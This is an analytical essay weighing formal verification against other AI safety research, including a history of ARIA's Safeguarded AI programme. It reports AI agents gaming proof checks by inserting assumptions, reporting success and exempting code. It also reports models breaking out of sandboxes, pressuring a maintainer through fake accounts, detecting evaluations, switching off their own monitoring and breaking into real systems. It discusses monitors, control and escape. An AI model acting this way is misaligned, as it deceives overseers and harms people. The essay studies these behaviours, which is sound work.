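If AI speeds up only the proofs, the time needed to produce a verified component will depend mostly on the specification and the world model. Suppose a component used to take 100 days, with 70 for the proof, 20 for the specification and 10 for the world model. If AI makes proving 20 times faster, the proof takes 3.5 days and the whole job takes 33.5, which is only about three times faster than before. Halving the specification time would then save ten days, while doubling the prover's speed again would save less than two.

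### Writing the right specification

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main bottleneck is checking whether a specification is right. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that appears twice. Both readings are easy to specify, and an AI could write a proved program for either, but only the user knows which one they meant.

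AI can still help users work out what they want a program to do. A system called TiCoder generates several programs for the same request and looks for inputs that give different results. It then shows the user a possible result, and the user says whether it is right. One such question would be enough for the duplicates example. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with this help.

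AI can also propose specifications. AI-written conditions on what a function should return caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. That rate is useful for testing, but a gatekeeper that relied on such conditions would let many bugs through.

Software can look for weak specifications too, by changing a correct result into a wrong one and checking whether the specification rejects it. Experts had rated as strong one AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always satisfies this, even when the lists are identical. The same kind of test would expose the flaw in the water tank's 95-litre rule, but only if somebody recognizes a dry tank as a wrong result.

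Most of these results concern small, self-contained functions. In larger projects, agents have produced valid proofs of the wrong properties. One of Philipp's programs used SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely. The agent swapped two pieces of data in the code that computes the encryption keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the data, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with a standard SSH program.

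The crash-safety theorem for xv6 had a worse flaw for a while. It was meant to show that files survive a power cut, but it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot. The agents had mentioned this in a long list of details in their notes, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

Agents may also weaken the task in order to pass. In another of Philipp's modules, the agent couldn't prove certain facts, so it inserted them as assumptions and reported success. After a new rule stopped this, the agent began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't ban these exemptions because some code needs them, so a person had to review each one.

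*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) concludes that AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them, a distinction that fits these cases. Its author directed AI agents in designing a verified network and submitting it for manufacture as a chip, over a few weeks of evenings and weekends.

### Models of physical things

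There has been much less progress on modelling the physical world. The xv6 project had nearly the best possible conditions, because engineers design processors to follow a written description, and the organization behind this one publishes a formal version of that description. Even the formal version contained a bug, which the proof exposed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to write their own models of the memory, the disk and other devices. They ran 77 tests to compare the complete model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies.

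Many of these didn't affect xv6, but some did. Their model of the disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk sometimes changed the order. They had to correct the model and then part of the proof.

Nothing like the 11-day Fermat proof seems to exist for a power grid, let alone for the effects of a new virus on the body. Philipp found that agents did well where a tool could quickly show them what was wrong but were unreliable otherwise, which suggests one reason. An agent can submit a proof, read the error and try again hundreds of times in a day, but finding out how often a valve jams after ten years in salty water requires old valves or good records. AI should speed up modelling a good deal by searching those records and suggesting failures the engineers forgot, but it can't supply missing measurements.

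So Dickson's doubts about modelling have held up better than the 2026 theorems might suggest. It is still unclear whether resolving them will take superintelligence.

### A better buy, or work that would happen anyway

Cheaper proofs should make verifying each property better value for money. Suppose proving that a server keeps its customers' programs apart would prevent £2 million of harm. If the proof takes 20 person-years at £100,000 each, it only breaks even. If it takes one person-year, the same benefit costs £100,000, and many properties that are less valuable become worth proving too.

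But AI also speeds up the alternatives, since the same agents can search for bugs, write tests and run experiments on neural networks. If proofs and the alternatives all took 20 times less effort, their ranking wouldn't change. Proving improves relative to the alternatives only to the extent that AI helps more with it. AI may well help more with proving, because a checker lets people rely on a million lines of AI-written proof without reading them, and nobody has a similar checker for explanations of what a neural network is doing.

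An argument for the opposite conclusion is that AI companies have their own reasons to build provers. Their customers want code that works, proving famous theorems is good publicity, and proof checkers can grade a model's attempts automatically during training. The Fermat proof came from a general-purpose model, and the xv6 agents ran on ordinary subscriptions. Philipp switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's partway through, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. None of these projects needed a prover paid for by a safety funder. If better provers are coming anyway, a funder that pays for one mostly gets it a little sooner than it would have for free.

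Suppose a proof takes ten person-years to write by hand today, but will take half a person-year with AI provers in two years' time. Starting now takes an extra 9.5 person-years of work and protects the system two years earlier. That could be worth it for software that already runs a dam, but not for a machine that nobody will build before 2029.

Such work can be overtaken quickly, as Buzzard's grant shows, but it isn't necessarily wasted. The Fermat proof builds on Mathlib, which existed before the agents started, and follows an account of the argument that three mathematicians wrote for human readers. Early work keeps its value better when others, including AI agents, can build on it.

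These two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Building a verified controller for a DNA synthesizer is a better use of research effort than it was in 2024, while spending a year making provers stronger is probably a worse one. ARIA made this kind of choice when it cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award.

The scarce work is now in specifications, world models, trustworthy checkers and adoption, but companies will pay for some of that too. A business that sells AI-written accounting software has good reason to find better ways to specify what that software should do. It has much less reason to work out which sequences a DNA synthesiser must not print, or what two governments should be able to check about each other's data centres. A safety researcher would probably add most by writing specifications that no customer is asking for. World models of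 physical systems are similar, except that the researcher also needs to know a lot about the system being modelled, such as a valve or a virus, or work with somebody who does.

Checkers are improving quickly. Alpöge's proof was compiled with a version of Lean that still had the flaw Trail of Bits had exploited in September, but Sutherland's checks showed that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out that trick. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. A gatekeeper that has to decide within a second still needs work, but that work may take fewer people than seemed likely in the summer.

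Adoption of verified software is harder to predict. If companies avoided it mainly because of cost, it should now spread without much help from safety funders. If they avoided it because patching works well enough for them, cheaper proofs alone won't change much. A water plant's operators would still need a reason to replace a controller that has worked for 15 years, an engineer to install the new one, and somebody to call when it rejects a command they think is safe.

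## What the same effort buys in other safety research

Someone who can write specifications for a DNA synthesiser could often do other useful safety work instead, and a funder could pay for that work. The main alternatives are alignment training, evaluations and interpretability. Their supporters say they address risks that proofs miss, especially the risk from what a model is trying to do. The methods do target those risks, but how much they reduce them is an empirical question. There is a good deal of evidence on this from 2026, some of it encouraging.

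### Sandbox escapes and what they measure

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where a program should do all its work. For the test, it deliberately weakens the sandbox so that a model can get out if it tries. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1 per cent. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that the newer model had also become better at finding flaws in software, so the drop wasn't simply because it was less able to get out.

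If training caused this fall, it made models less likely to try to leave a sandbox. A proof can show that a model is unable to leave, but it doesn't affect whether the model tries. A model that tries less often is safer everywhere, including in settings that no proof covers.

But 3.1 per cent is still a high rate for an agent that works all day. Over 100 such scenarios, one would expect about three violations instead of 39, and at least one is almost certain. The result is also weaker evidence about the risks proofs miss than it seems, because using files from outside a sandbox is a breach of access control, which engineers can specify and prove things about. Researchers would need to test separately whether training also reduces manipulation.

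The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something like this after its July incident, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. So these models could recognise the harm, but their training hadn't reliably stopped them from causing it.

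Newer Claude models did better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have detected more often that they were being tested.

### A model that suspects a test

The second explanation is hard to dismiss. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this may not be sure of it, and may behave well regardless, but its good scores are difficult to interpret.

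Take two invented models. One misbehaves 3.1 per cent of the time, whatever it thinks is going on. The other misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the second model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, its score is

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

The two models get the same score, but if the second rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave there almost ten times as often as the first.

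Researchers could tell the two models apart by looking only at runs where the model expressed no suspicion. Out of 1,000 runs, there would be about 40 of these, and the first model would misbehave in roughly one of them and the second in 12. This works only if the model writes its suspicions down, and UK AISI reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

Test awareness mainly weakens evaluations as evidence that a model is safe. They are still a good way to find faults, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. This limits the claim that evaluations cover risks proofs miss, because evaluations can reveal a misaligned model but can't do much to show that a model is aligned.

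Other evaluations measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones. In November, METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR did this work without pay, and Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary. This is far weaker evidence than a theorem, but nobody has a theorem about whether a model can automate AI research and development.

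Evaluation work can produce results quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early.

Evaluations can also go wrong. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and several of its teams worked on security before it could resume most of them around the start of October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter limits on internet access among the changes. Engineers can specify limits like these, so a researcher who proved that a test environment was sealed would also help evaluators.

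Evaluations reduce harm only when somebody acts on the results. Companies may be getting more willing to act. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the company's 30 November announcement that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Interpretability with a deadline

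Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full explanation of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

A full explanation would have been the most serious alternative to a gatekeeper, because people who could read a model's aims directly might not need to contain a model with unknown aims. The change of direction at both companies suggests that nobody should count on such an explanation soon, though neither team has shown that it is impossible.

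Unlike proofs, the more modest work can sometimes reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss more. Lindsey's team has had some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on this. The team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

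The same deadline would rule out only some proof work. The verified xv6 kernel took 102 days. The American rule that new benchtop DNA synthesisers must refuse unauthorised jobs takes full effect in October 2027, so a proof about one of those machines could be useful within a year. A world model of how viruses enter human cells almost certainly couldn't be useful that soon.

### How crowded each field is

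The staff figures in the table come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. They are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

| Approach | What it can reach | Evidence by late 2026 | Time to a usable result | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of narrow properties | Harm through software and machines that people can specify | Proved code has held up well; most faults lie around it | Months for software, unknown for complex physical systems | 10–100 on guaranteed safe AI |
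| Alignment training | What a model tends to do, in any situation | Far fewer sandbox violations, for disputed reasons | Months | More than 500 |
| Evaluations | Dangers that people can then act on | Good at finding faults, poor at ruling them out | Weeks to months | 100+ on capabilities, 100+ on attacking models to find faults, 30–60 on whether models hide bad aims |
| Interpretability | Reasoning that a model doesn't write down | Monitors in use, but not reliable enough to depend on | 6 to 18 months is Anthropic's aim | 100–200 on reverse engineering, 50–100 on splitting a network's activity into features, 30–60 on practical tools |
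| AI control | Bad actions by a model that may be misaligned | OpenAI and Anthropic now run monitors | About two years from early research to use | 5–50 |

Guaranteed safe AI has a much smaller headcount than alignment training, but the two figures count different things. The alignment training figure includes the teams at most AI companies that adjust a model after its initial training, and much of their work makes the product more useful as well as safer. The guaranteed safe AI figure of 10 to 100 people excludes those who verify cryptographic code for a living, because Arb Research doesn't cover computer security. Many more people know how to prove things about software than apply that skill to AI risk.

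Money is harder to compare. Arb Research lists a call in which Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, or about $1.9 million per area if divided evenly. The £18 million that ARIA moved within its programme is more than half the amount offered in that call, so guaranteed safe AI may be short of people but not of money.

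AI control, the closest alternative to a gatekeeper, has about as few researchers as guaranteed safe AI, and companies already use some of its results. This weakens the argument that guaranteed safe AI deserves more effort because it is neglected. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had control measures in place when the institute began studying them. But OpenAI's agents have since switched off some of their own monitoring, and a proof of access control could help prevent that. The first few people to work on such proofs might add more than the next few to work on monitors, because the monitors already exist and need protecting.

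### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a funder can pay ten researchers for three years, either to prove narrow properties or to do alignment research. A rough formula for the value of each choice is

*value = share of total risk reached × fraction of that risk removed × chance of success in time × chance that it would not happen anyway*

Every number in this table is invented.

| | Proofs, if they reach 10% of the risk | Proofs, if they reach 3% of the risk | Alignment research |
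|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total risk reached | 10% | 3% | 60% |
| Fraction of that removed | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of success in time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance it would not happen anyway | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Share of total risk removed | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Alignment research gets a large share because a model's aims affect everything it does. Its fraction is small because ten people would be joining several hundred who have probably made the easier improvements already. Its last input is low because companies want well-behaved models for commercial reasons. The proof researchers get 80 per cent for that input, on the assumption that they choose properties nobody else is paying for. Their 5 per cent has to allow for attackers who switch to an unproved system when they encounter a proved one.

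With these inputs, proofs and alignment research are worth the same if proofs address 4.5 per cent of the total risk. Proofs are worth more than twice as much as alignment research if they address 10 per cent, and less than alignment research if they address 3 per cent.

Because the inputs multiply, a large enough error in any of them could reverse the answer. Informed people could easily disagree tenfold about how much of the danger passes through systems that people can specify, but they are unlikely to disagree that much about whether a team can finish a certain proof in three years. Somebody who shares Omohundro's hope of locking down infrastructure might put the share of danger at 30 per cent, while somebody who shares Dickson's doubts might put it at 1 per cent. This input matters most, and better theorem provers do little to settle it.

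Changing the last input can also reverse the answer, and funders have some control over it because they choose the project. Irving writes that safety work inside AI companies tends to use a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that outsiders have far more scope than he used to think. If no company would try the alignment project, its last input might be 80 per cent instead of 30. That would raise the project's value to 0.24 per cent, which is higher than the value of the proofs even if the proofs address 10 per cent of the risk.

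Proofs, by contrast, can lose value. If the ten researchers verify software that a company would soon have verified anyway, their last input might fall to 20 per cent and their value to 0.05 per cent, even in the favourable case. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page already lists work on formal verification of software at a much larger scale. The provers are also improving without help from safety funders. Anthropic's agents needed 11 days for their first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model did it in 30 hours. A neglected project in either field can therefore be worth more than a typical project in the other.

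### People and money that cannot easily move

The formula assumes the ten researchers are equally good at both jobs. Suppose proofs reach only 3 per cent of the risk, so an average researcher would do better to choose alignment research. A proof specialist should still keep working on proofs if they would be less than two-thirds as productive as a typical alignment researcher after switching, because 0.06 is two-thirds of 0.09. A specialist who spent the first year of a three-year project retraining would be exactly two-thirds as productive over the whole project, even if they matched a typical alignment researcher for the remaining two years.

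The approaches also differ in the access they require. Irving notes that some alignment research is easiest inside an AI company, because it requires training very capable models or examining their internal workings in full. A university researcher may not be able to do that research, but can prove properties of a pump controller without anyone's permission.

However, this argument for staying put is getting weaker. AI agents can now do most of the proving, so ten years' practice at writing proofs by hand is worth less. Skill at writing specifications is still scarce, but it might transfer quite well to designing evaluations, which also requires deciding what a good result would look like and then finding out how a model could achieve it by cheating.

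Some of the money can't be moved to other AI safety research either. Arb Research lists both ARIA and Coefficient Giving as funders of guaranteed safe AI. Coefficient Giving also supports interpretability and evaluations, so its money has good alternative uses in AI safety. ARIA's money is public research funding that might otherwise have gone to a subject unrelated to AI.

Suppose the three-year proof project costs £3 million, and a water agency contributes £2 million that it would otherwise spend on new pipes. The safety funder then pays only £1 million. Even if the proofs apply to just 3 per cent of the risk, the funder's £1 million removes 0.06 per cent of the total, whereas £1 million spent on alignment research removes 0.03 per cent. But this holds only if the agency wouldn't have paid for the whole project by itself. Society also loses the pipes that the agency's £2 million would have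 bought.

### The next hundred people

A single figure for each project also doesn't show how quickly returns fall. People often assume, as a rough rule, that each doubling of a field adds the same value, so an extra researcher in a field of *N* people adds value proportional to 1/*N*. If 50 people work on guaranteed safe AI and 500 on alignment training, one more person adds ten times as much value in the smaller field, provided that doubling either field would be equally valuable. Under this rule, alignment training is the better choice only if doubling it would add more than ten times as much value as doubling guaranteed safe AI. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work on guaranteed safe AI, so that ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 50.

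The advantage shrinks as people move. If 50 people left alignment training for guaranteed safe AI, guaranteed safe AI would have 100 people and alignment training would have 450, and the factor of ten would fall to 4.5. So someone could consistently want the first 20 recruits to work on proofs and the next 200 to do something else.

### Defences that fail together

Irving plans to start an organisation with several different alignment projects, because "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work". If five approaches each have an independent 10 per cent chance of working, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one works.

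By the same reasoning, adding a fairly poor defence can be better than improving a good one. Suppose a trained model still attempts some serious harm in 10 per cent of dangerous situations. A funder could pay for better training, which would halve this to 5 per cent, or for a gate that stops 70 per cent of the attempts. The gate is a much worse defence than the training, but combined with the existing training it would let through 10% × 30% = 3%, so it is the better purchase.

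Now suppose that half of the training's failures have a cause that also defeats the gate, perhaps because the same people forgot about this kind of harm when they trained the model and when they wrote the specification. The gate then lets through all of that half and 30% of the other half, or 5% + 1.5% = 6.5%, so better training leaves fewer failures.

Proofs may not fail in the same cases as the other methods, because a proof about a gate doesn't depend on how openly the model behaves while people are watching. Training, evaluations and monitoring all depend on that to some extent. If a model hides its suspicion that it is being tested, the evaluation may overstate how well the training worked, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may miss that suspicion too.

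Separate defences can still fail at the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blames poor operational security, and also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An attempt to prove from the real settings that no message could leave the test network would have exposed the misconfiguration, but so would a simpler check, such as trying to load a web page.

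### What people do with a guarantee

The formula also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour after hearing the result. Suppose a gate prevents 90 per cent of the accidents that an AI's commands to a power grid would otherwise cause. If the operator hears that the system is guaranteed safe and lets the AI give ten times as many commands, there will be as many accidents as there were without the gate. If the AI gives 20 times as many commands, there will be twice as many accidents as there were without the gate.

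A good test result can have the same effect. A company that sees violations fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent may give the new model access to far more systems. If the model then has 13 times as many opportunities to commit violations, it will commit slightly more of them than before. But people who see a figure of 3.1 per cent can tell that the model sometimes misbehaves, whereas people who see the word "guaranteed" can't tell what could still go wrong. A proved controller's guarantee ought to be accompanied by its assumptions.

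## How the largest funded programme changed course

The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British research agency ARIA, has £59 million to spend between mid-2024 and the end of 2027. About halfway through, ARIA cancelled one of the programme's three parts and repurposed another. David Dalrymple, who founded the programme, handed it over and moved to alignment research.

### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to answer a common doubt about formal guarantees.

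| Part | The doubt | The planned answer | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Modelling software for experts who aren't mathematicians | Larger than planned, but still mostly theory |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably met such a specification couldn't compete | A trained controller that outperforms unproved ones in simulation | Cancelled |
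| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that runs one in practice | Moved from physical systems to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple also hoped the demonstrations would help persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems could protect the world from AI that had got out of control. In 2024 he estimated that people expected this approach to take 30 years of research and to earn only 3 per cent of the profits of unrestricted AI. He thought a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, and that the approach would then actually take 10 years and earn 20 per cent.

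These numbers affect whether countries would want to agree to use gatekeepers, as a game with invented scores shows. Two countries each decide whether to use gatekeepers or race ahead without them. If both use gatekeepers, each scores 10, and if both race, each scores 4. If only one races, it scores 8 and the other scores 0. A country should use gatekeepers if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. But if gatekeepers took 30 years and earned almost nothing, the score for both using them might fall from 10 to 3, and neither country would want the agreement even if it trusted the other completely.

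### The award that ARIA stopped

ARIA (2025) first offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to develop proposals for the machine-learning part. In June 2025, ARIA then invited bids for a single grant of £18 million. The winner had to be a British non-profit with excellent computer security, a board devoted to the public interest, and promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. A bid could include up to 10 pages on the research and up to 40 on how the organisation would work.

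ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities ARIA was about to fund, and that he would probably turn down every bid. When he told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, the latter asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

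ARIA had already asked the bidders much the same question. They had to predict how much their own work would improve their results, while allowing for general AI progress. In 2026, ordinary AI subscriptions were enough to verify the xv6 kernel, which suggests that Dalrymple's answer was right. The timetable was also a problem, because ARIA's other teams planned to finish the modelling and proof-checking tools in August or September 2027, which would have left the machine-learning team only about four months to use them.

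But ARIA was also trying to create a secure organisation that would decide, in the public interest, who could use the results, and general AI progress doesn't create such an organisation.

### From power grids to software

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications. It had planned to choose two to four areas, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, that July and to have products or pilot schemes by the end of 2027. The first-phase projects continued. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

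ARIA explains on its programme page that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than an all-purpose chatbot. This made sense if companies might keep AI with dangerous uses away from the public, and ARIA concluded that AI progress had disproved that hypothesis. This explanation has little to do with grids or medicines. A gatekeeper still helps the power station where it is installed, but it does little about an AI that anyone can use elsewhere.

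That conclusion now looks a little too strong. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners in April 2026, and in November it stopped the general release of new advanced models. Companies do sometimes hold models back, though nobody can count on all of them to.

Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. Ammann writes in the new thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims at societal resilience, which means making society harder to damage even if others use AI recklessly.

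ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme that put verified software into a helicopter. Dalrymple had argued for cybersecurity before she arrived, though her experience may have made it an easy choice. He pointed out that researchers get results faster in software than in physical systems, and suggested starting with a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send many of the signals they used to send over their own wires.

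In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that defenders have a natural advantage against purely digital attacks. These attacks send a program data that makes it do something its designers didn't intend. A proof that no data can do this would rule out all such attacks. ARIA deliberately leaves out phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and attacks that exploit the physical hardware.

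ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust defence against them would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The benefit would probably be smaller than the cost of those attacks, because some criminals would switch to phishing. ARIA's more modest claim that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining dangers seems right.

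The call offered £20 million. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue" teams, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify software, and one "red" team to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks on a piece of software, the red team spends a week trying to break it, and the blue team spends the last week studying the attacks and choosing its next target. ARIA expects a blue team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 a cycle on computing. Over eight cycles, that could reach £1.6 million, about half of a typical grant.

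By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Even at the lowest advertised rate, eight blue teams would use the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the red team. But ARIA was still inviting bids on its funding page in early December, so some awards may have been smaller than planned, or ARIA may have found more money.

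The first cycle was originally scheduled to end in late October. The programme page describes what the projects are meant to verify but gives no results from the red team, so it is too early to judge the new plan by its outcomes.

### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple said in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he still thinks the original method is technically feasible. He thinks engineers could build a container that even a superintelligence couldn't escape for another 20 or 30 years, and could safely get work out of the superintelligence by asking it only questions with provably unique answers.

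Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. For an economy of £3 trillion, about the size of Britain's, that is £150 billion to £360 billion a year. This is a rough personal estimate, and it assumes that people would have time to write all the specifications. They would also need the world models. He imagines many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, checking those models with help from AI.

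Employing 100,000 scientists at £100,000 each would cost £10 billion a year. That would be good value if the method opened up even a tenth of that work, but ARIA's entire £59 million would pay them for only about two days. A funder of ARIA's size can therefore only build tools and hope that others will fund the rest.

Dalrymple no longer expects the method to arrive in time to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. In 2022 he predicted that it would take five to ten years, which many people thought far too optimistic. That forecast still points to some time between 2027 and 2032, but AI has moved faster than the schedule allowed for, and he now thinks the method would need to be ready already. When he gave the interview, a document of several hundred pages setting out the theory of world modelling was due in September, and he expected useful tools at the end of 2027, roughly on schedule.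 In August, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as still active.

Dalrymple has also given up on an agreement to slow down AI development. One reason is China's effort to make advanced chips without machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced chip-making equipment. He argues that even if the effort fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect it to succeed that an agreement no longer makes sense for them.

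Dalrymple also thinks that people have seen AI as less dangerous since about 2024. If each country in the game above now expects to score 11 when both race and 10 when both use gatekeepers, neither wants the agreement any more, even though the gatekeepers work as well as before. However, he thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict their most capable models to vetted organisations, because both could still keep racing.

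Much of his change of mind comes from optimism about alignment. The episode's title puts his estimate of the chance of doom at 5 per cent. For years he has questioned new language models to see whether they were becoming wise, and since 2025 he has mostly liked the answers. He also points to experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it became malicious in unrelated ways. He infers that good traits are linked too, so training a model to be good in one respect tends to improve it in others.

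He gives these experiments less weight than his own "non empirical vibes", which other people can't easily check. UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 also fits his view poorly, because the model often attacked when it could tell that attacking would harm people. His change of mind is worth taking seriously because he had strong reasons to defend the original plan, but it is weak evidence that alignment is nearly solved.

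Dalrymple's new plan uses proofs differently. He expects many well-behaved AI systems and some rogue ones, and wants the well-behaved ones to be able to prove things to each other so that they can cooperate in defence. The interviewer wondered whether even a good AI might have a one in a thousand chance of turning on its user. Dalrymple replied that 20 such AIs working together would never produce a majority for betrayal. If each independently has a one in a thousand chance of turning on a given day, the chance that at least 11 do so is below one in 10^27. But if they all share a hidden flaw that has a one in a thousand chance of being triggered that day, the chance of a majority is still one in a thousand. Dalrymple would reduce this danger by giving the AIs different instructions and, ideally, using models from different companies.

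### Three readings of the change

Critics such as Dickson could see all this as support for their objection, since the programme's founder has moved to alignment, the physical applications have gone, and the modelling tools are still mostly theory. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposals had already raised the political problem in 2024, predicting that compulsory proofs would be too uncompetitive to catch on.

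But Dickson mainly expected world models to be the obstacle, and ARIA cancelled the second phase before this could be tested. It gave AI progress as the reason, not a failed attempt to model a power grid. The £18 million went to more tools for modelling and proof rather than to the work critics preferred, and £20 million is going to cybersecurity projects that depend on proofs.

Dalrymple's account suggests that the method was sound and only the politics failed. This explains why he left the programme while still believing in the engineering, and why Ammann dropped the aim of an international agreement. It doesn't explain the £18 million award, which ARIA cancelled because it expected others to produce much the same thing.

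It also somewhat understates the original plan's weakness. If a method has a 50 per cent chance of working and governments have a 20 per cent chance of adopting it, the plan has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of adoption falls to 2 per cent, the plan's chance falls to 1 per cent, even if the mathematics is just as good. Anyone comparing the plan with other safety research in 2024 needed to account for the chance that governments would adopt it.

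A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, so it needs customers but not a treaty. The narrow properties may therefore always have been the most valuable part of the programme. This fits ARIA's decision to fund software, and also one of Dalrymple's examples. To protect people from engineered diseases, he would have a superintelligence design automated factories for protective equipment and prove that they make only masks and not, say, drones, without anyone having to prove anything about a virus.

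This reading explains the spending best, but the spending shows only where ARIA expects proofs to work soon. Other projects might still do more good. ARIA should also ask whether its new projects would happen without its funding, as it did with the machine-learning award. Google, for example, has strong reasons to protect Android devices and might pay for some of that work anyway.

The new plan also depends on progress in alignment. Ammann says it is an open question how much proof work people can get from unreliable AI agents, and whether it is safe to assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. A checker can reject a bad proof from a hostile agent, but it can't make the agent look for a good one. Some alignment research may make good proofs easier to get, so even a funder interested only in proofs might have reason to pay for it.

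ARIA was choosing among projects within a programme about mathematical guarantees, so its choices can't show whether £59 million would have done more good in interpretability or evaluations. A few people also made the biggest decision quickly, in response to about a year of AI progress. If AI had advanced more slowly, they might have kept the original plan, and that plan might have looked farsighted.

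The cybersecurity projects could still provide some useful evidence about proofs. ARIA could pay another team £3 million to harden one of the same programs with ordinary testing and a memory-safe language. The red team could then attack both versions, a comparison that HACMS never ran.
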